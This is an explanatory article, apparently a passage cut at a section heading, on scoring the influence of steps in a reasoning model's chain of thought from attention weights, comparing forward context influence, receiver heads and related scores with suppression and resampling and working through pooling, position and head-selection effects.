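# Using attention weights to find the most influential steps in a model's chain of thought

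## Attention, reasoning steps and three meanings of influence

Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate working, called a reasoning trace, before they give an answer. A trace often runs to thousands of words, and some parts matter more than others. For example, one sentence may set the plan for everything after it, while another only restates a sum. One of the least compute-intensive ways to look for the sentences that matter is to use the model's attention weights, which it computes anyway. These weights measure how strongly each piece of text draws on each earlier piece. If later steps put a lot of attention on an earlier step, that step may be influential. The best-known score of this kind, forward context influence (FCI), adds up the attention that a step receives from steps well after it.

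How far to trust such a score depends on what an attention weight is, and on what one means by influence.

### How attention works

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that revise them. The model uses the latest token's final vector to compute a probability for every possible next token. It draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

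*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the design that most current language models use. Each layer of a transformer combines a feed-forward network, which processes every position in the text separately, with attention, which carries information from one position to another. Attention is an obvious place to look for influence because, within a single pass through the model, it is the only route from an earlier token to a later one.

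Attention comes in parallel units called heads. From each token's current vector, a head computes three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys settle where information comes from, and values are the information itself. To work out how much one token should draw on another, the head multiplies the query of the first with the key of the second, entry by entry, and adds up the products. The result is large when the two vectors point the same way. With Q and K for the tables of all queries and keys, and d for the length of a key vector, the full calculation is:

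attention weights = softmax(QKᵀ/√d + mask)

Dividing by √d stops the scores from growing with the dimension of the vectors. The mask leaves the scores of the current token and earlier tokens unchanged, and adds minus infinity to the score of every later token. Softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results.

For example, the third token in a four-token text might have scores of 2, 1 and 0 for the first three tokens. The mask sets its score for the fourth to minus infinity. Softmax raises e to the power of each score, which gives 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 0, then divides each result by their total, 11.11. The resulting weights are 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 and 0, which sum to 1. The fourth token's weight is 0 because e to the power of minus infinity is 0. The first token in a text can attend only to itself, so it gives itself a weight of 1.

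Each token therefore has a fixed total of attention in each head, so more attention to one earlier token means less for the others. In a table with a row for each attending token and a column for each token attended to, every row sums to 1 and every entry above the diagonal is zero. The column totals vary, because some tokens receive a lot of attention from later tokens and others almost none. Scores such as FCI are calculated by adding up columns.

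The head then multiplies each value vector by its weight, adds the results, and passes the sum through one more learned matrix before adding it to the token's own vector. A weight of 0.67 means that 67% of a value vector goes into the sum, but it doesn't measure how much that vector affects the model's next word. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) studied very small transformers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* and showed that which token a head copies from is completely separable from what it copies and how it writes the copy down. If the value vector is close to zero, even a large weight on it adds almost nothing to the token's vector.

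Models also have many heads. The original transformer had 8 in each attention block and 6 layers in each stack. DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the mid-sized reasoning model used in much of the work on influence scores, has 48 layers of 40 heads, or 1,920 in all, and each head has its own table of weights for the same text.

### Reasoning traces and their steps

Making models show their working began as a prompting technique. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put a few worked examples before each question. In one example, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three, so he has 5 + 6 = 11. Large models then wrote out steps for the new question too, and the largest ones more than doubled their scores on a set of school mathematics problems. Wei and colleagues called the intermediate steps a chain of thought.

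"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" includes two control experiments that bear on influence. In one, the model wrote a row of dots in place of the working, and in the other it wrote the working only after the answer. Neither did much better than having no working. Extra computing time alone does not seem to explain the gain, which suggests that the content of the steps and their position before the answer matter.

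Developers later trained models to reason this way without examples in the prompt. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, counts OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, released in September 2024, as the first reasoning models. Developers typically train such models by reinforcement learning, having them attempt many problems and rewarding the attempts that end in a correct answer.

The traces can be long. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on a method for grading written reasoning, reports averages from 503 tokens for gpt-oss-120b to 5,199 for QwQ-32B. Length also depends on the effort setting the user chooses. On problems from AIME 2026, an American mathematics competition, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's answers grow from 4,600 tokens at low effort to 11,400 at high effort, according to *Exstill* (2026).

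Traces this long are unwieldy to analyze token by token. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025), the starting point for the scores discussed here, studied 20 traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on hard mathematics problems. The traces averaged 4,208 tokens and 144 sentences. At that length, each head produces about 8.9 million weights, and the 1,920 heads together produce some 17 billion. Grouping tokens into sentences leaves about 10,400 entries per head.

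The smaller table is also easier to interpret. A single token such as "the" or "=" rarely means much alone, but Bogdan and Macar argue in a plain-language account of the work that a sentence often states a single proposition. A paragraph may contain several reasoning steps. Some later studies nevertheless split the trace at blank lines, so a step can be a whole block of text.

Even the sentence is not a fully consistent unit. The averages in *TRACE* imply 17 tokens per sentence for gpt-oss-120b and 130 for QwQ-32B. This nearly eightfold gap probably arose because the software that splits the text detected few sentence endings in QwQ's output, not because QwQ writes sentences that much longer. A step's score depends on where the step begins and ends, so results from studies that split their traces differently are not directly comparable.

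### Three questions about influence

Suppose some friends are planning a weekend away in a group chat, and early on Ana writes, "Let's go by train." There are at least three ways to find out how influential her message was, and they can give different answers.

One way is to count how often people scroll back to Ana's message while they write later ones. Another is to hide her message from everyone who writes after her, leave the rest of the chat in place, and see how their messages change. They may hardly change, because Ben has already replied that there are seats on the 9:15. The third is to go back to the moment before Ana wrote, have her write something else ("Let's hire a car"), and let the conversation run on from there. After enough repetitions, you can compare the outcomes. The group might end up in a different town, or someone else might suggest the train two messages later and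 the weekend would go ahead as before.

The answers differ for ordinary reasons. People will often scroll back to a message with the booking reference, and hiding it would cause real trouble at the station. But a different reference number would not have changed where everyone went.

For a reasoning trace, the corresponding questions are:

- How much does later text attend to the step? The attention weights answer this directly, and one pass of the model over the finished trace is enough to collect them.
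- How does later text change if the step is hidden? Researchers block later tokens from attending to the step, a technique called attention suppression, and measure the change in the model's predictions.
- How does the answer change if the model had written something else there? Researchers have the model rewrite the trace from that point many times, which they call resampling, and compare the final answers.

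The practical case for attention scores is that they take far less computation than sampling continuations. Bogdan and colleagues drew 100 continuations for each sentence, so covering every sentence of an average trace in their set would take about 14,400 continuations.

One of the paper's traces shows how the questions can lead to different sentences. The problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasons that five digits at four bits each make 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary once its initial zero is dropped. In sentence 13, the model proposes converting the number to decimal first, which leads it to 19. Resampling identifies this sentence as the most important in the trace. The paper prints five alternatives to it, three of which ended in a wrong answer.

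Bogdan and Macar list different sentences as drawing high attention, namely 20, 34, 42, 46, 59 and 64. Several of these start a calculation or point out a conflict between results. Suppression shows links between pairs of sentences, such as the link from sentence 12, which expresses doubt about the first answer, to sentence 66, which gives leading zeros as the explanation. Which sentence counts as most influential in this trace therefore depends on the method, though a single trace gives little evidence of how often the measures disagree.

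Part of the difference comes from the routes that each method covers. Rewriting a step changes everything the model writes afterward, so resampling measures the step's total effect, including any effect that passes through the sentences in between. Suppression leaves those sentences in place and aims to measure only the direct effect, which can be substantial. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) took existing traces, replaced only the first token, and kept the following stretch of text unchanged. The length of the remaining reasoning still changed, so the first token's effect did not pass solely through the words that came next.

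Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found in *Thought Branches* that models often bring a removed idea back later in the trace, so resampling only once can make an important step look dispensable. They therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed out. They also stress that any one trace is just a sample. The model draws its tokens at random, so the same prompt could have produced many other traces, and the attention weights from one trace give no direct information about the others.

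FCI addresses only the first of the three questions. The word "influence" in its name reflects a hypothesis about what attention does, and computing the score does not test that hypothesis.

### Where the scores came from

In June 2025, Bogdan and colleagues released *Thought Anchors*, which used all three approaches to study which sentences in a trace influence the rest. Their attention measure relied on "receiver heads", a minority of heads whose long-range attention concentrates on a few earlier sentences, and it ignored attention between sentences fewer than four apart. The paper treats heavy attention as a plausible mechanism by which an important sentence might affect later ones, but notes that attention weights do not measure causality.

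Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), at Tsinghua University, the video company Kuaishou and other institutions, introduced the name FCI in September 2025 in *Attention as a Compass*. They were working on a different problem, how to train reasoning models by having the model return to chosen points in its own traces and try new continuations. Each continuation takes computing time, so the choice of points matters. Earlier methods cut traces at fixed lengths or where the model was most uncertain about the next token. Liu and colleagues instead branched at steps with high FCI. They cited Bogdan and colleagues as part of their motivation and used the same minimum distance of four steps. The conference version appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

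*Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* (Li, Dong and colleagues, October 2025), from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese technology company Alibaba, introduced a score for single tokens. The score, future attention influence (FAI), averages the attention that a token receives from a window of later tokens, using only heads that tend to attend far back in the text. It was also intended for training. Standard reinforcement learning gives every token in a successful answer the same credit, and the researchers wanted to give more to the tokens on which later reasoning depends. The paper appeared at ICML, another leading conference, in 2026, with a lay summary that describes the added computation as negligible.

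Also in October 2025, several of the researchers behind the original attention analysis published *Thought Branches*, claiming in its subtitle that interpreting a model's reasoning "requires resampling". The group that first proposed the attention score was now focusing on the compute-intensive causal test, while teams that wanted a low-compute training signal had adopted the score.

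## Building the score within one attention head

To compute FCI, a researcher first scores the steps of a trace separately for each head. Within one head, this takes four stages: collecting the attention weights, cutting the trace into steps, pooling the weights between tokens into weights between steps, and adding up the weight each step receives from later steps. Each stage involves a choice, and some of these choices affect which steps score highest.

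### Collecting the weights

A researcher gives the model the question followed by the finished text, and the model processes all the tokens in a single forward pass. Because of the causal mask, a token's attention weights depend only on the text up to that token, so the pass reproduces the weights the model computed while writing, apart from rounding differences. The pass takes far less time than the original writing because it processes the same tokens in parallel instead of one after another.

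Memory is a bigger problem. Ordinary attention code gives each head a square table with a row and a column for every token. At 4,208 tokens, the average length in the set that Bogdan and colleagues studied, each table has 17.7 million cells, including the zeros above the diagonal, which make up nearly half. Across the 1,920 heads of R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the tables hold about 34 billion numbers. At two bytes each, they take up 68 GB, more than twice as much as the model's parameters. Doubling the length of the trace quadruples the memory, so at 32,768 tokens, the longest response that Liu and colleagues allowed in their evaluations, the tables for a model of this size would take up about 4,100 GB.

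Fast attention code avoids the problem by never building the table. The usual method, flash attention, works through the text in small blocks. For each block, it computes the weights, uses them to add value vectors to a running total, and discards them. The model's output is the same, but the weights aren't saved for anyone to read afterward.

Li and colleagues faced this problem during training, because their software for generating responses and updating the model both relied on flash attention. They added a third copy of the model that used standard attention and ran each finished response through it once. After every training update, they copied the new parameters to this third copy. They also kept the attention weights from only five layers, evenly spaced within the middle third of the network. In R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, keeping five of the 48 layers would reduce the 68 GB to about 7 GB.

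To cover every layer, the code can process one layer at a time. The token weights for a layer's 40 heads take about 1.4 GB. After pooling them into steps, the code can delete them and move on to the next layer. For a trace of 144 sentences, the pooled tables for all 1,920 heads take about 80 MB.

Bogdan and colleagues say that attention weights take little compute to obtain because, unlike resampling and suppression, they require no further pass after the trace is finished. This is true only if the code that generated the trace saved the weights, which is unusual for long responses. Even with the extra pass, the method takes little compute. *AttnPO* (2026), which uses the attention of selected heads to give credit to individual steps in training, also describes its method as low-overhead.

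### Cutting the trace into steps

Liu and colleagues start a new step wherever the response contains two consecutive line breaks. Bogdan and colleagues treat each sentence as a step. Li and colleagues score every token separately, without grouping tokens into steps.

Blank lines are easy to detect and follow the model's own layout, but the resulting blocks can vary widely in length. Liu and colleagues print a full response to the question of how many three-digit numbers are divisible by both 11 and 5. Its first block has four sentences and 66 words, while a later block is just "Let me compute that." In the calculations that follow, nearly every line is its own block, but an earlier block contains nine sentences of trial and error.

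Sentences vary in length too. In the trace about the base-16 number 66666, one sentence is "Hmm, let's see" and another has 37 words. Mathematical writing also does not divide neatly into sentences. The splitting software made "So, the number is:" one sentence and the formula after the colon the next. Attention from later text to the formula therefore does not count toward the score of the sentence that introduces it. Splitting at blank lines might have kept the two together.

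Scoring single tokens avoids these decisions, but a high score on one token does not show how much of the surrounding text belongs to the same idea.

Where the trace ends can also affect the scores. Liu and colleagues split up the entire response, and in their printed example a worked solution follows the reasoning. That solution restates the main results, such as the first multiple (110) and the last (990), so the steps that first produced them may receive extra attention from it. Bogdan and colleagues analyzed only the sentences before the model had settled on an answer, meaning that more than 98% of resampled continuations gave the same one.

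### Pooling token weights into step weights

Let A(t, s) be the weight that a later token t gives to an earlier token s in one head. Suppose step j, with n(j) tokens, comes after step k, with n(k) tokens. The weights from step j to step k form a rectangle in the head's table, with n(j) rows and n(k) columns. Pooling replaces this rectangle with a single number, α(j, k), which measures how strongly step j attends to step k. Doing this for every pair of steps gives the step-to-step attention matrix.

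Bogdan and colleagues take the mean over all pairs of tokens:

α(j, k) = (sum of A(t, s) over all t in step j and all s in step k) / (n(j) × n(k))

*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) presents a method for finding the step at which an AI agent made its mistake. This method instead averages attention over the later step's tokens and sums it over the earlier step's tokens. The result is the share of a later token's attention that goes, on average, to the whole earlier step. *Reasoning Denoiser* (2026) also sums over the earlier step's tokens, but it uses only the attention from the last token of the final answer.

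A small example shows how much the rule matters. A later step has ten tokens, and each gives a weight of 0.02 to every token in a short step of five tokens and 0.004 to every token in a long step of 50.

| Pooling rule | Short step (5 tokens) | Long step (50 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over all token pairs | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| Mean over later tokens, sum over earlier tokens | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Sum over all token pairs | 1.0 | 2.0 |

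The short step scores five times as high as the long one under the mean over token pairs, but only half as high under the other two rules. Another drawback of the full sum is that it gives more weight to longer later steps, so a later step of 50 tokens would count five times as much as one of ten.

The mean over pairs measures how much attention a typical token in the earlier step receives. Summing over that step's tokens instead measures the total attention the step receives, so a long step can score high through length alone. The mean, however, can hide one important token in a long step. If a 50-token step contains one crucial number that receives a weight of 0.20 while the other tokens receive nothing, its mean is 0.004, the same as if the 0.20 had been spread evenly over all 50. *AIR* (2025), a method for choosing training examples, also averages over the tokens in a step, but it averages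 a change in the model's prediction error rather than attention.

Liu and colleagues mention only "aggregating" the token scores at the level of steps, without specifying how. This omission matters more for blank-line blocks than it would for sentences, because the blocks differ so much in length. If a head spread its attention evenly over tokens, summing would give the 66-word opening block about 16 times the weight of "Let me compute that," while averaging would give them equal weight.

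The size of the published scores suggests that the team averaged attention over token pairs. A chart in the conference version by Liu and colleagues plots FCI for the roughly three dozen steps of that response, on an axis from 0 to 0.10. If the rule were instead to average over later tokens and sum over earlier ones, a head that spread its attention evenly over 36 steps of equal length would give step 10 a score of about 0.99, nearly ten times the top of the axis. Because FCI takes the highest score that any head gives, every head would have to score far below that level to fit the chart. Under the mean over token pairs, with steps averaging 30 tokens, the same head would give step 10 a score of about 0.03, which fits. A second chart shows average scores for whole problems on an axis from 0 to 0.20, which also fits averaging better. This evidence is indirect, so anyone who wants to reproduce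 the scores exactly will need to take the rule from the code, which Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) released that October under the name *AttnRL*.

Whatever the rule, entries on the matrix's diagonal measure attention within a step, and entries below it measure attention from later steps to earlier ones. *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks* (2026) makes the same distinction for a step-to-step map of gradient-weighted attention. If many later steps attend to one earlier step, that earlier step's column shows up as a vertical stripe.

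### Adding up the column

For a trace of T steps, the score of step k in one head is the sum of its column, starting a fixed distance below the diagonal:

y(k) = α(k+Δ, k) + α(k+Δ+1, k) + … + α(T, k)

The gap, Δ, is the smallest distance between steps that counts toward the score, usually 4. With a gap of 4, the sum for step 10 starts with the attention from step 14 and leaves out step 10's attention to itself and the attention from steps 11, 12 and 13. The last four steps of any trace score zero because no later step is far enough away.

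Suppose a trace has eight steps, and one head has no preference among them, so that every entry in its matrix on or below the diagonal is 0.05. (The rest of its attention goes to the question.)

| Step | Later steps that count | Sum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 6, 7, 8 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 7, 8 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 5 to 8 | none | 0 | undefined |

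Every later step attends equally to every earlier step, yet the sum for step 1 is four times the sum for step 4. Now suppose that step 8 attends three times as strongly to step 4 as to the others, so that this entry is 0.15. Step 4 is then the only step that receives extra attention, but its sum is 0.15, still less than the 0.20 of step 1. Its mean also rises to 0.15, which is the highest mean of any step.

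Bogdan and colleagues use the column mean. Two papers that measure influence between steps without using attention weights do the same. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) ranks steps by their mean influence on the steps that follow. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) computes both a plain average over later steps and an exponentially weighted one.

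One reason to use the sum instead of the mean is that the mean hides how many later steps draw on a step. If 60 later steps draw on one step and only two draw on another, the first has arguably influenced the trace more. The mean is also unreliable for steps near the end of the trace, where it averages few entries. In the example, the mean for step 4 depends entirely on step 8. But the sum combines how strongly later steps attend to a step with how many later steps there are, and the second depends only on the step's position.

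### What the gap leaves out

Neighboring sentences usually attend strongly to each other because each continues the last. Bogdan and colleagues introduced the gap to focus on distant connections. Without it, this local attention could outweigh the rest. The paper's main text counts pairs of sentences at least four apart, which matches the formula above, but an appendix describes leaving out the four entries immediately below the diagonal, which would start the count at five. The difference is unlikely to matter much in a trace of 144 sentences.

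The unit used to measure the gap matters more. Four blocks can be much longer than four sentences, and the length of the gap can change within a single trace. In the model response printed by Liu and colleagues, one early block begins the search for the smallest and largest multiples of 55. The score skips the next three blocks, which contain 21 sentences. The three blocks skipped after "Let me compute that." are one-line calculations that subtract, divide and add one. They contain the entire computation that the step introduces, so its score counts attention only from the block that states the result onward.

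The 66666 trace has a similar step, "Let me compute each term," but the arithmetic there takes a dozen sentences, so most of it lies beyond the gap. Two steps with the same function can therefore score differently because their calculations differ in length.

The gap may also exclude many important dependencies. *understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applied masking to a model's reasoning about legal cases and found that dependencies between adjacent sentences dominated. It also found long-range dependencies, but according to the post, many of them may reflect repeated words rather than reasoning. A step could influence the whole trace by passing its effect from one sentence to the next, while receiving little direct attention from distant sentences.

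### How position affects the score

The eight-step example used equal entries to keep the arithmetic simple. In a real head, each token has a fixed total of attention to share out, so the entries tend to shrink as the trace grows. A more realistic baseline is a head that spreads its attention evenly over everything so far. If all steps are equally long, and setting the question aside, step 2 then gives half its attention to step 1 and half to itself. Step 50 gives a fiftieth to each step, and in general step j gives each step 1/j. (These figures sum over the earlier step's tokens. Averaging over them would divide every score by the number of tokens in a step and leave the ranking unchanged.)

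In a trace of 100 steps, the score of step 10 is 1/14 + 1/15 + … + 1/100, which comes to 2.01. Step 50 gets 0.63 and step 90 gets 0.07. Step 10 scores 28 times as high as step 90 even though the head spreads its attention equally over the steps available to it. The top fifth of steps by this score are steps 1 to 20, which complicates any experiment that hides high-scoring steps and measures the damage.

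Dividing by the number of entries removes most of this difference. The means are 0.023 for step 10, 0.013 for step 50 and 0.010 for step 90. The remaining gap of a little over two to one comes from what Bogdan and colleagues call the dilution of attention. In their example, only two sentences attract heavy attention by sentence 20, so each gets half of the attention from the next few sentences. By sentence 100 there might be ten such sentences, each getting a tenth. The mean for an early sentence includes the period of low competition, which late sentences miss.

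Bogdan and colleagues also describe a proximity effect that works in the opposite direction. Sentences usually attend more to recent text than to distant text. In a trace of 120 sentences, every sentence that can attend to sentence 100 is at most 20 sentences away. Sentence 20 has later sentences up to 100 away, and those distant sentences lower the average attention it receives.

Comparing the even head with one whose attention fades by 10% with each step back shows both effects. The figures below are again for a trace of 100 equally long steps and a gap of 4.

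| Step | Even head: sum | Even head: mean | Fading head: sum | Fading head: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.01 | 0.023 | 0.75 | 0.009 |
| 50 | 0.63 | 0.013 | 0.65 | 0.014 |
| 90 | 0.07 | 0.010 | 0.34 | 0.049 |

The sum gives higher scores to early steps in both heads, though the difference is smaller in the fading head. The mean also gives higher scores to early steps in the even head, but in the fading head it gives higher scores to late steps, with step 90 scoring more than five times as high as step 10. Neither head's attention depends on the content of the steps. Switching from the sum to the mean therefore does not remove the effect of position, and the direction of that effect can depend on the head.

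Bogdan and colleagues see no reason to expect dilution and proximity to cancel out. They considered reweighting the matrices by position but used only the gap, which they acknowledge does not fully deal with proximity. They found no sign in exploratory checks that position invalidated their findings, but they still list position as a limitation that confounds the receiver-head analysis.

One possible correction is to divide each score by the score that an even head would give the same step. This takes almost no compute, because it needs only the position and length of each step. However, it would not correct for proximity, and it would make the scores of late steps very sensitive to noise. The baseline for step 90 is only 0.07, so a small fluctuation in attention could double its corrected score. Another option is to compare each entry with the average entry at the same distance. *Local Causal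 Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* averages its own influence scores this way, along the diagonals of its matrix, but it uses the averages to describe how influence fades, not to correct the scores.

Scores also depend on trace length. In a trace of 200 steps, the even head would give step 10 a score of 2.70 instead of 2.01. The average over all steps rises too, from 0.50 in a trace of 20 steps to 0.84 in a trace of 100. It is therefore risky to compare scores between traces, for instance to decide which of two problems required more long-range reasoning. *Reasoning Denoiser* similarly notes that its own attention score is useful in aggregate across many examples but can vary with the length and structure of individual traces.

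### A fixed window as a partial remedy

FAI, the token-level score, limits the effect of position by counting attention only from a fixed window of later tokens. For a token at position s, Li and colleagues average the attention it receives from the tokens at positions s + 10 to s + 50.

For most tokens, the average therefore covers 41 later tokens at the same distances. This prevents a token from gaining an advantage because it comes early and has more text after it, or because it comes near the end and has only close successors. The exceptions are the last 50 tokens, whose windows are cut short by the end of the trace, including the final ten, which have no window.

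Dilution is still a problem. If a head spread its attention evenly over all earlier tokens, a token at position 100 would score about 0.0078 and a token at position 4,000 about 0.00025, roughly a 31-fold difference. The problem is smaller in short responses. Li and colleagues ran most of their training with a limit of 1,024 tokens, partly because long-range dependencies can dilute the effect of attention-based methods. They also report that high-scoring tokens become more frequent as a response approaches its final answer. Dilution alone would produce the opposite pattern, so the heads they used do not spread their attention evenly.

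The window limits FAI to short-range attention. Sentences in the traces that Bogdan and colleagues studied average 29 tokens, so a window that closes after 50 tokens ends within about the next two sentences. A sentence-level FCI with a gap of 4 would skip three whole sentences, or about 88 tokens, before counting any attention. At that sentence length, FAI covers only distances that FCI would exclude, and it doesn't count attention that a token receives from 2,000 tokens later.

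## Combining the scores of many heads and layers

A column sum or mean gives a step's score for only one head. The 1.5-billion-parameter model on which Liu and colleagues tested FCI has 336 heads, so each step has 336 scores. In R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, each sentence has 1,920. To rank the steps, a researcher has to combine these scores into one per step, and the rule for combining them can change which step ranks first.

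### The maximum and the mean

FCI keeps the highest score that any head gives to the step:

FCI(k) = maximum of y(k) over all heads in all layers

This example uses the eight-step trace again, with a gap of 4, and a model with ten heads. Nine heads are diffuse, with every entry at 0.05 as before. The tenth is narrow. Its entries are all 0.01, except that step 3 receives 0.30 from step 7 and 0.26 from step 8. The table leaves out steps 5 to 8, which again get no score.

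| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum in each diffuse head | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Sum in the narrow head | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.01 |
| Maximum of the sums (FCI) | 0.20 | 0.15 | **0.56** | 0.05 |
| Mean of the sums | **0.184** | 0.138 | 0.146 | 0.046 |
| Mean of the column means | 0.046 | 0.046 | **0.073** | 0.046 |

The maximum ranks step 3 first because one head attends to it strongly. The mean of the sums ranks step 1 first, even though no head attends to it strongly, because its early position slightly raises its sum in each diffuse head. The mean of the column means removes that advantage, so step 3 comes first again.

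The number of heads matters too. With five diffuse heads, the mean of the sums still ranks step 3 first, but with six or more it ranks step 1 first. The mean of the column means always ranks step 3 first in this example, but step 3's lead is 0.27 divided by the number of heads, which is 0.027 with ten heads and 0.00014 with 1,920. In a real model, small irregularities in the other heads could easily hide a lead that small. The maximum stays at 0.56 however many diffuse heads there are.

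FCI adds up the column within each head before it takes the maximum, so it favors steps that a single head attends to repeatedly over steps that later text attends to through several heads. Suppose step 7 attends to an earlier step through one head with a weight of 0.30, and step 8 attends to it through another head with the same weight. If all other entries are 0.01, the step's column sums to 0.31 in each head, and the maximum is 0.31. Taking the maximum for each pair of steps first and then adding would give 0.60.

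Taking the maximum also means that different heads can determine the scores of different steps. In the example, the narrow head determines the score of step 3 and the diffuse heads determine the others, so the final ranking doesn't match any single head's ranking.

The alternative is to choose a group of heads first and average only those. The published methods choose them in quite different ways.

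### Receiver heads

Bogdan and colleagues identify receiver heads, the ones that concentrate on a few earlier sentences, by their kurtosis. This statistic is high when a few values lie far from the rest. The procedure has five steps:

1. In each trace, compute the head's column mean for every sentence, using only pairs at least four sentences apart.
2. Subtract the average of these values and divide by their standard deviation.
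3. Raise each result to the fourth power and take the average. This is the head's kurtosis for that trace.
4. Average the kurtosis over all the traces and rank the heads by it.
5. Take the heads at the top of the ranking, and score each sentence by its average column mean in those heads.

The fourth power makes outliers dominate. A sentence one standard deviation from the average contributes 1 to the sum, while a sentence four standard deviations away contributes 256. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. (Some software subtracts 3 from the result, which leaves the ranking of heads unchanged.)

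Suppose a trace has 100 scored sentences, and a head gives some of them one high value and the rest one low value. The head's kurtosis is 98 if one sentence gets the high value, 18 if five do, and 3.3 if 20 do, which is barely above the kurtosis of a bell curve. Choosing heads by high kurtosis therefore finds those that give high values to very few sentences. It would miss a head that reliably marked the most useful fifth of a trace, although a fifth is the share of steps that Liu and colleagues treat as high-scoring.

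Position also has some effect on kurtosis. In a trace of 100 steps, a head whose attention fades by 10% with each step back has a kurtosis between 4 and 5, because its column means are highest for the last few steps. This is still far below the kurtosis of a head that focuses on one sentence.

Kurtosis also ignores the overall size of the weights. A head that gives one sentence a weight of 0.002 and the others 0.0001 has the same kurtosis as a head that gives one sentence 0.2 and the others 0.01. But the last stage averages the scores without rescaling them, so the second head would count 100 times as much as the first.

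Bogdan and colleagues averaged over different numbers of heads in different analyses. They used the top 16 to compare types of sentence, the top 32 for the trace about the number 66666, and the top 64 to compare attention with resampling. For a second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, they used 64 to compare sentence types because the differences were larger than with 16, although the same types scored highest either way. Sixty-four heads are about 3% of the heads in the Qwen model and 6% in the Llama model. Choosing the number after seeing the results can make a pattern look stronger than it is, so the direction of these differences is better evidence than their size.

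### How consistent receiver heads are

If receiver heads have a stable role, the same heads should have high kurtosis on different problems. Bogdan and colleagues split their ten problems in half, computed each head's kurtosis on both halves and found a correlation of 0.67. The standard correction for using only half the data at a time puts the reliability of the full set at about 0.80, so the differences between heads are fairly consistent. But the correlation covers all 1,920 heads, so it doesn't show how many of the top 16 in one half would also be in the top 16 in the other.

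Receiver heads also tend to attend to the same sentences. Among the 16 heads with the highest kurtosis, the average correlation between two heads' sentence scores was 0.60, compared with 0.45 for randomly chosen heads. Most of the agreement is therefore not specific to receiver heads. Any two heads will agree to some extent if both favor sentences in certain positions, or if both attend to punctuation, which Li and colleagues found draws extra attention in many layers and heads.

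The location of these heads varies between models. In R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, kurtosis rises through the layers, and some heads in the late layers have especially high values. R1-Distill-Llama-8B also has a minority of heads with high kurtosis, but they are not concentrated in late layers. A rule that selected late layers would therefore suit only the Qwen model.

Bogdan and colleagues also tested whether training a model to reason makes its heads narrower. They gave the traces from the Qwen reasoning model to its base model, the version without reasoning training, and identified receiver heads in both. The sentences at the top of the ranking received 1.8 times as much attention in the reasoning model as in the base model, and sentences lower down received less. This would suggest that the narrowing has something to do with reasoning, but the same comparison showed no difference for Llama. The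 researchers call their conclusion "somewhat tenuous," and receiver heads may turn out to be a common feature of language models that reasoning training sometimes strengthens. (Removing them lowers accuracy more than removing other heads does, but only when the researchers remove about a quarter of all heads.)

### Heads that look far back

Li and colleagues choose heads by distance instead of narrowness. For each token in the response, they multiply the weight on every earlier token by the number of positions between the two, and add up the results. Averaging over the tokens of the response gives the head's mean look-back distance:

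d = average over response tokens t of [ sum over s ≤ t of A(t, s) × (t − s) ]

They rank all heads by this distance, take the top 30% and average their attention tables. FAI is the average attention a token receives in the combined table. They use the bottom 30%, the local heads, for a separate score of how far back each token attends.

Qwen3-4B-Base, the model in their analysis, has 1,152 heads, so FAI averages about 346 of them, or 30%. During training the team reads only five layers, which contain 160 heads in this model, and 30% of those is 48. A single head has little effect on an average over that many heads, whether it is unusual or especially informative.

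A head can have a long look-back distance without attending to distant reasoning. The sum includes the question, so a head can rank high by attending mostly to the prompt. In the ten-head example, counting the question as one step before step 1, the narrow head has a mean distance of 4.15 steps and the diffuse heads have 3.75. The narrow head ranks first mainly because most of its attention goes to the question. The top 30% would be this head and two diffuse ones. Their column means would average 0.127 for step 3 and 0.037 for each of the other scored steps, so the rule gives the expected answer here, but partly by accident.

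Heads that attend almost entirely to an attention sink at the start of the prompt would rank even higher. They give so little attention to the response that they mostly lower every token's score without changing the order of the tokens much.

Li and colleagues checked whether their long-range heads and Bogdan and colleagues' receiver heads pick out the same tokens. They had Qwen3-4B-Base answer 70 grade-school mathematics problems, computed FAI from each group of heads, and located its peaks. Of the peaks from receiver heads, 60.8% were also peaks from long-range heads, compared with 22.4% expected if peaks were placed at random. They conclude that the two ways of choosing heads support each other.

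The overlap is substantial, but the 22.4% baseline comes from random positions, not random heads. If most heads give extra attention to the same punctuation marks, two random groups of heads would also share many peaks. The 0.45 correlation between random heads in the Qwen-14B experiment suggests that a baseline from random heads could be well above 22.4%. The analysis also counted attention from all later tokens, not just the window that the team uses in training, so the result supports the choice of heads more directly than it supports the training score.

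Reading only the middle third of the layers could miss some receiver heads. In R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which has 48 layers, the middle third runs from layer 16 to layer 32, but the receiver head that Bogdan and colleagues use as an illustration is in layer 36. Li and colleagues trained different models, so this isn't an error in their results, but anyone who applies their shortcut to another model should first check where its receiver heads are.

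### Heads chosen by how well they find essential steps

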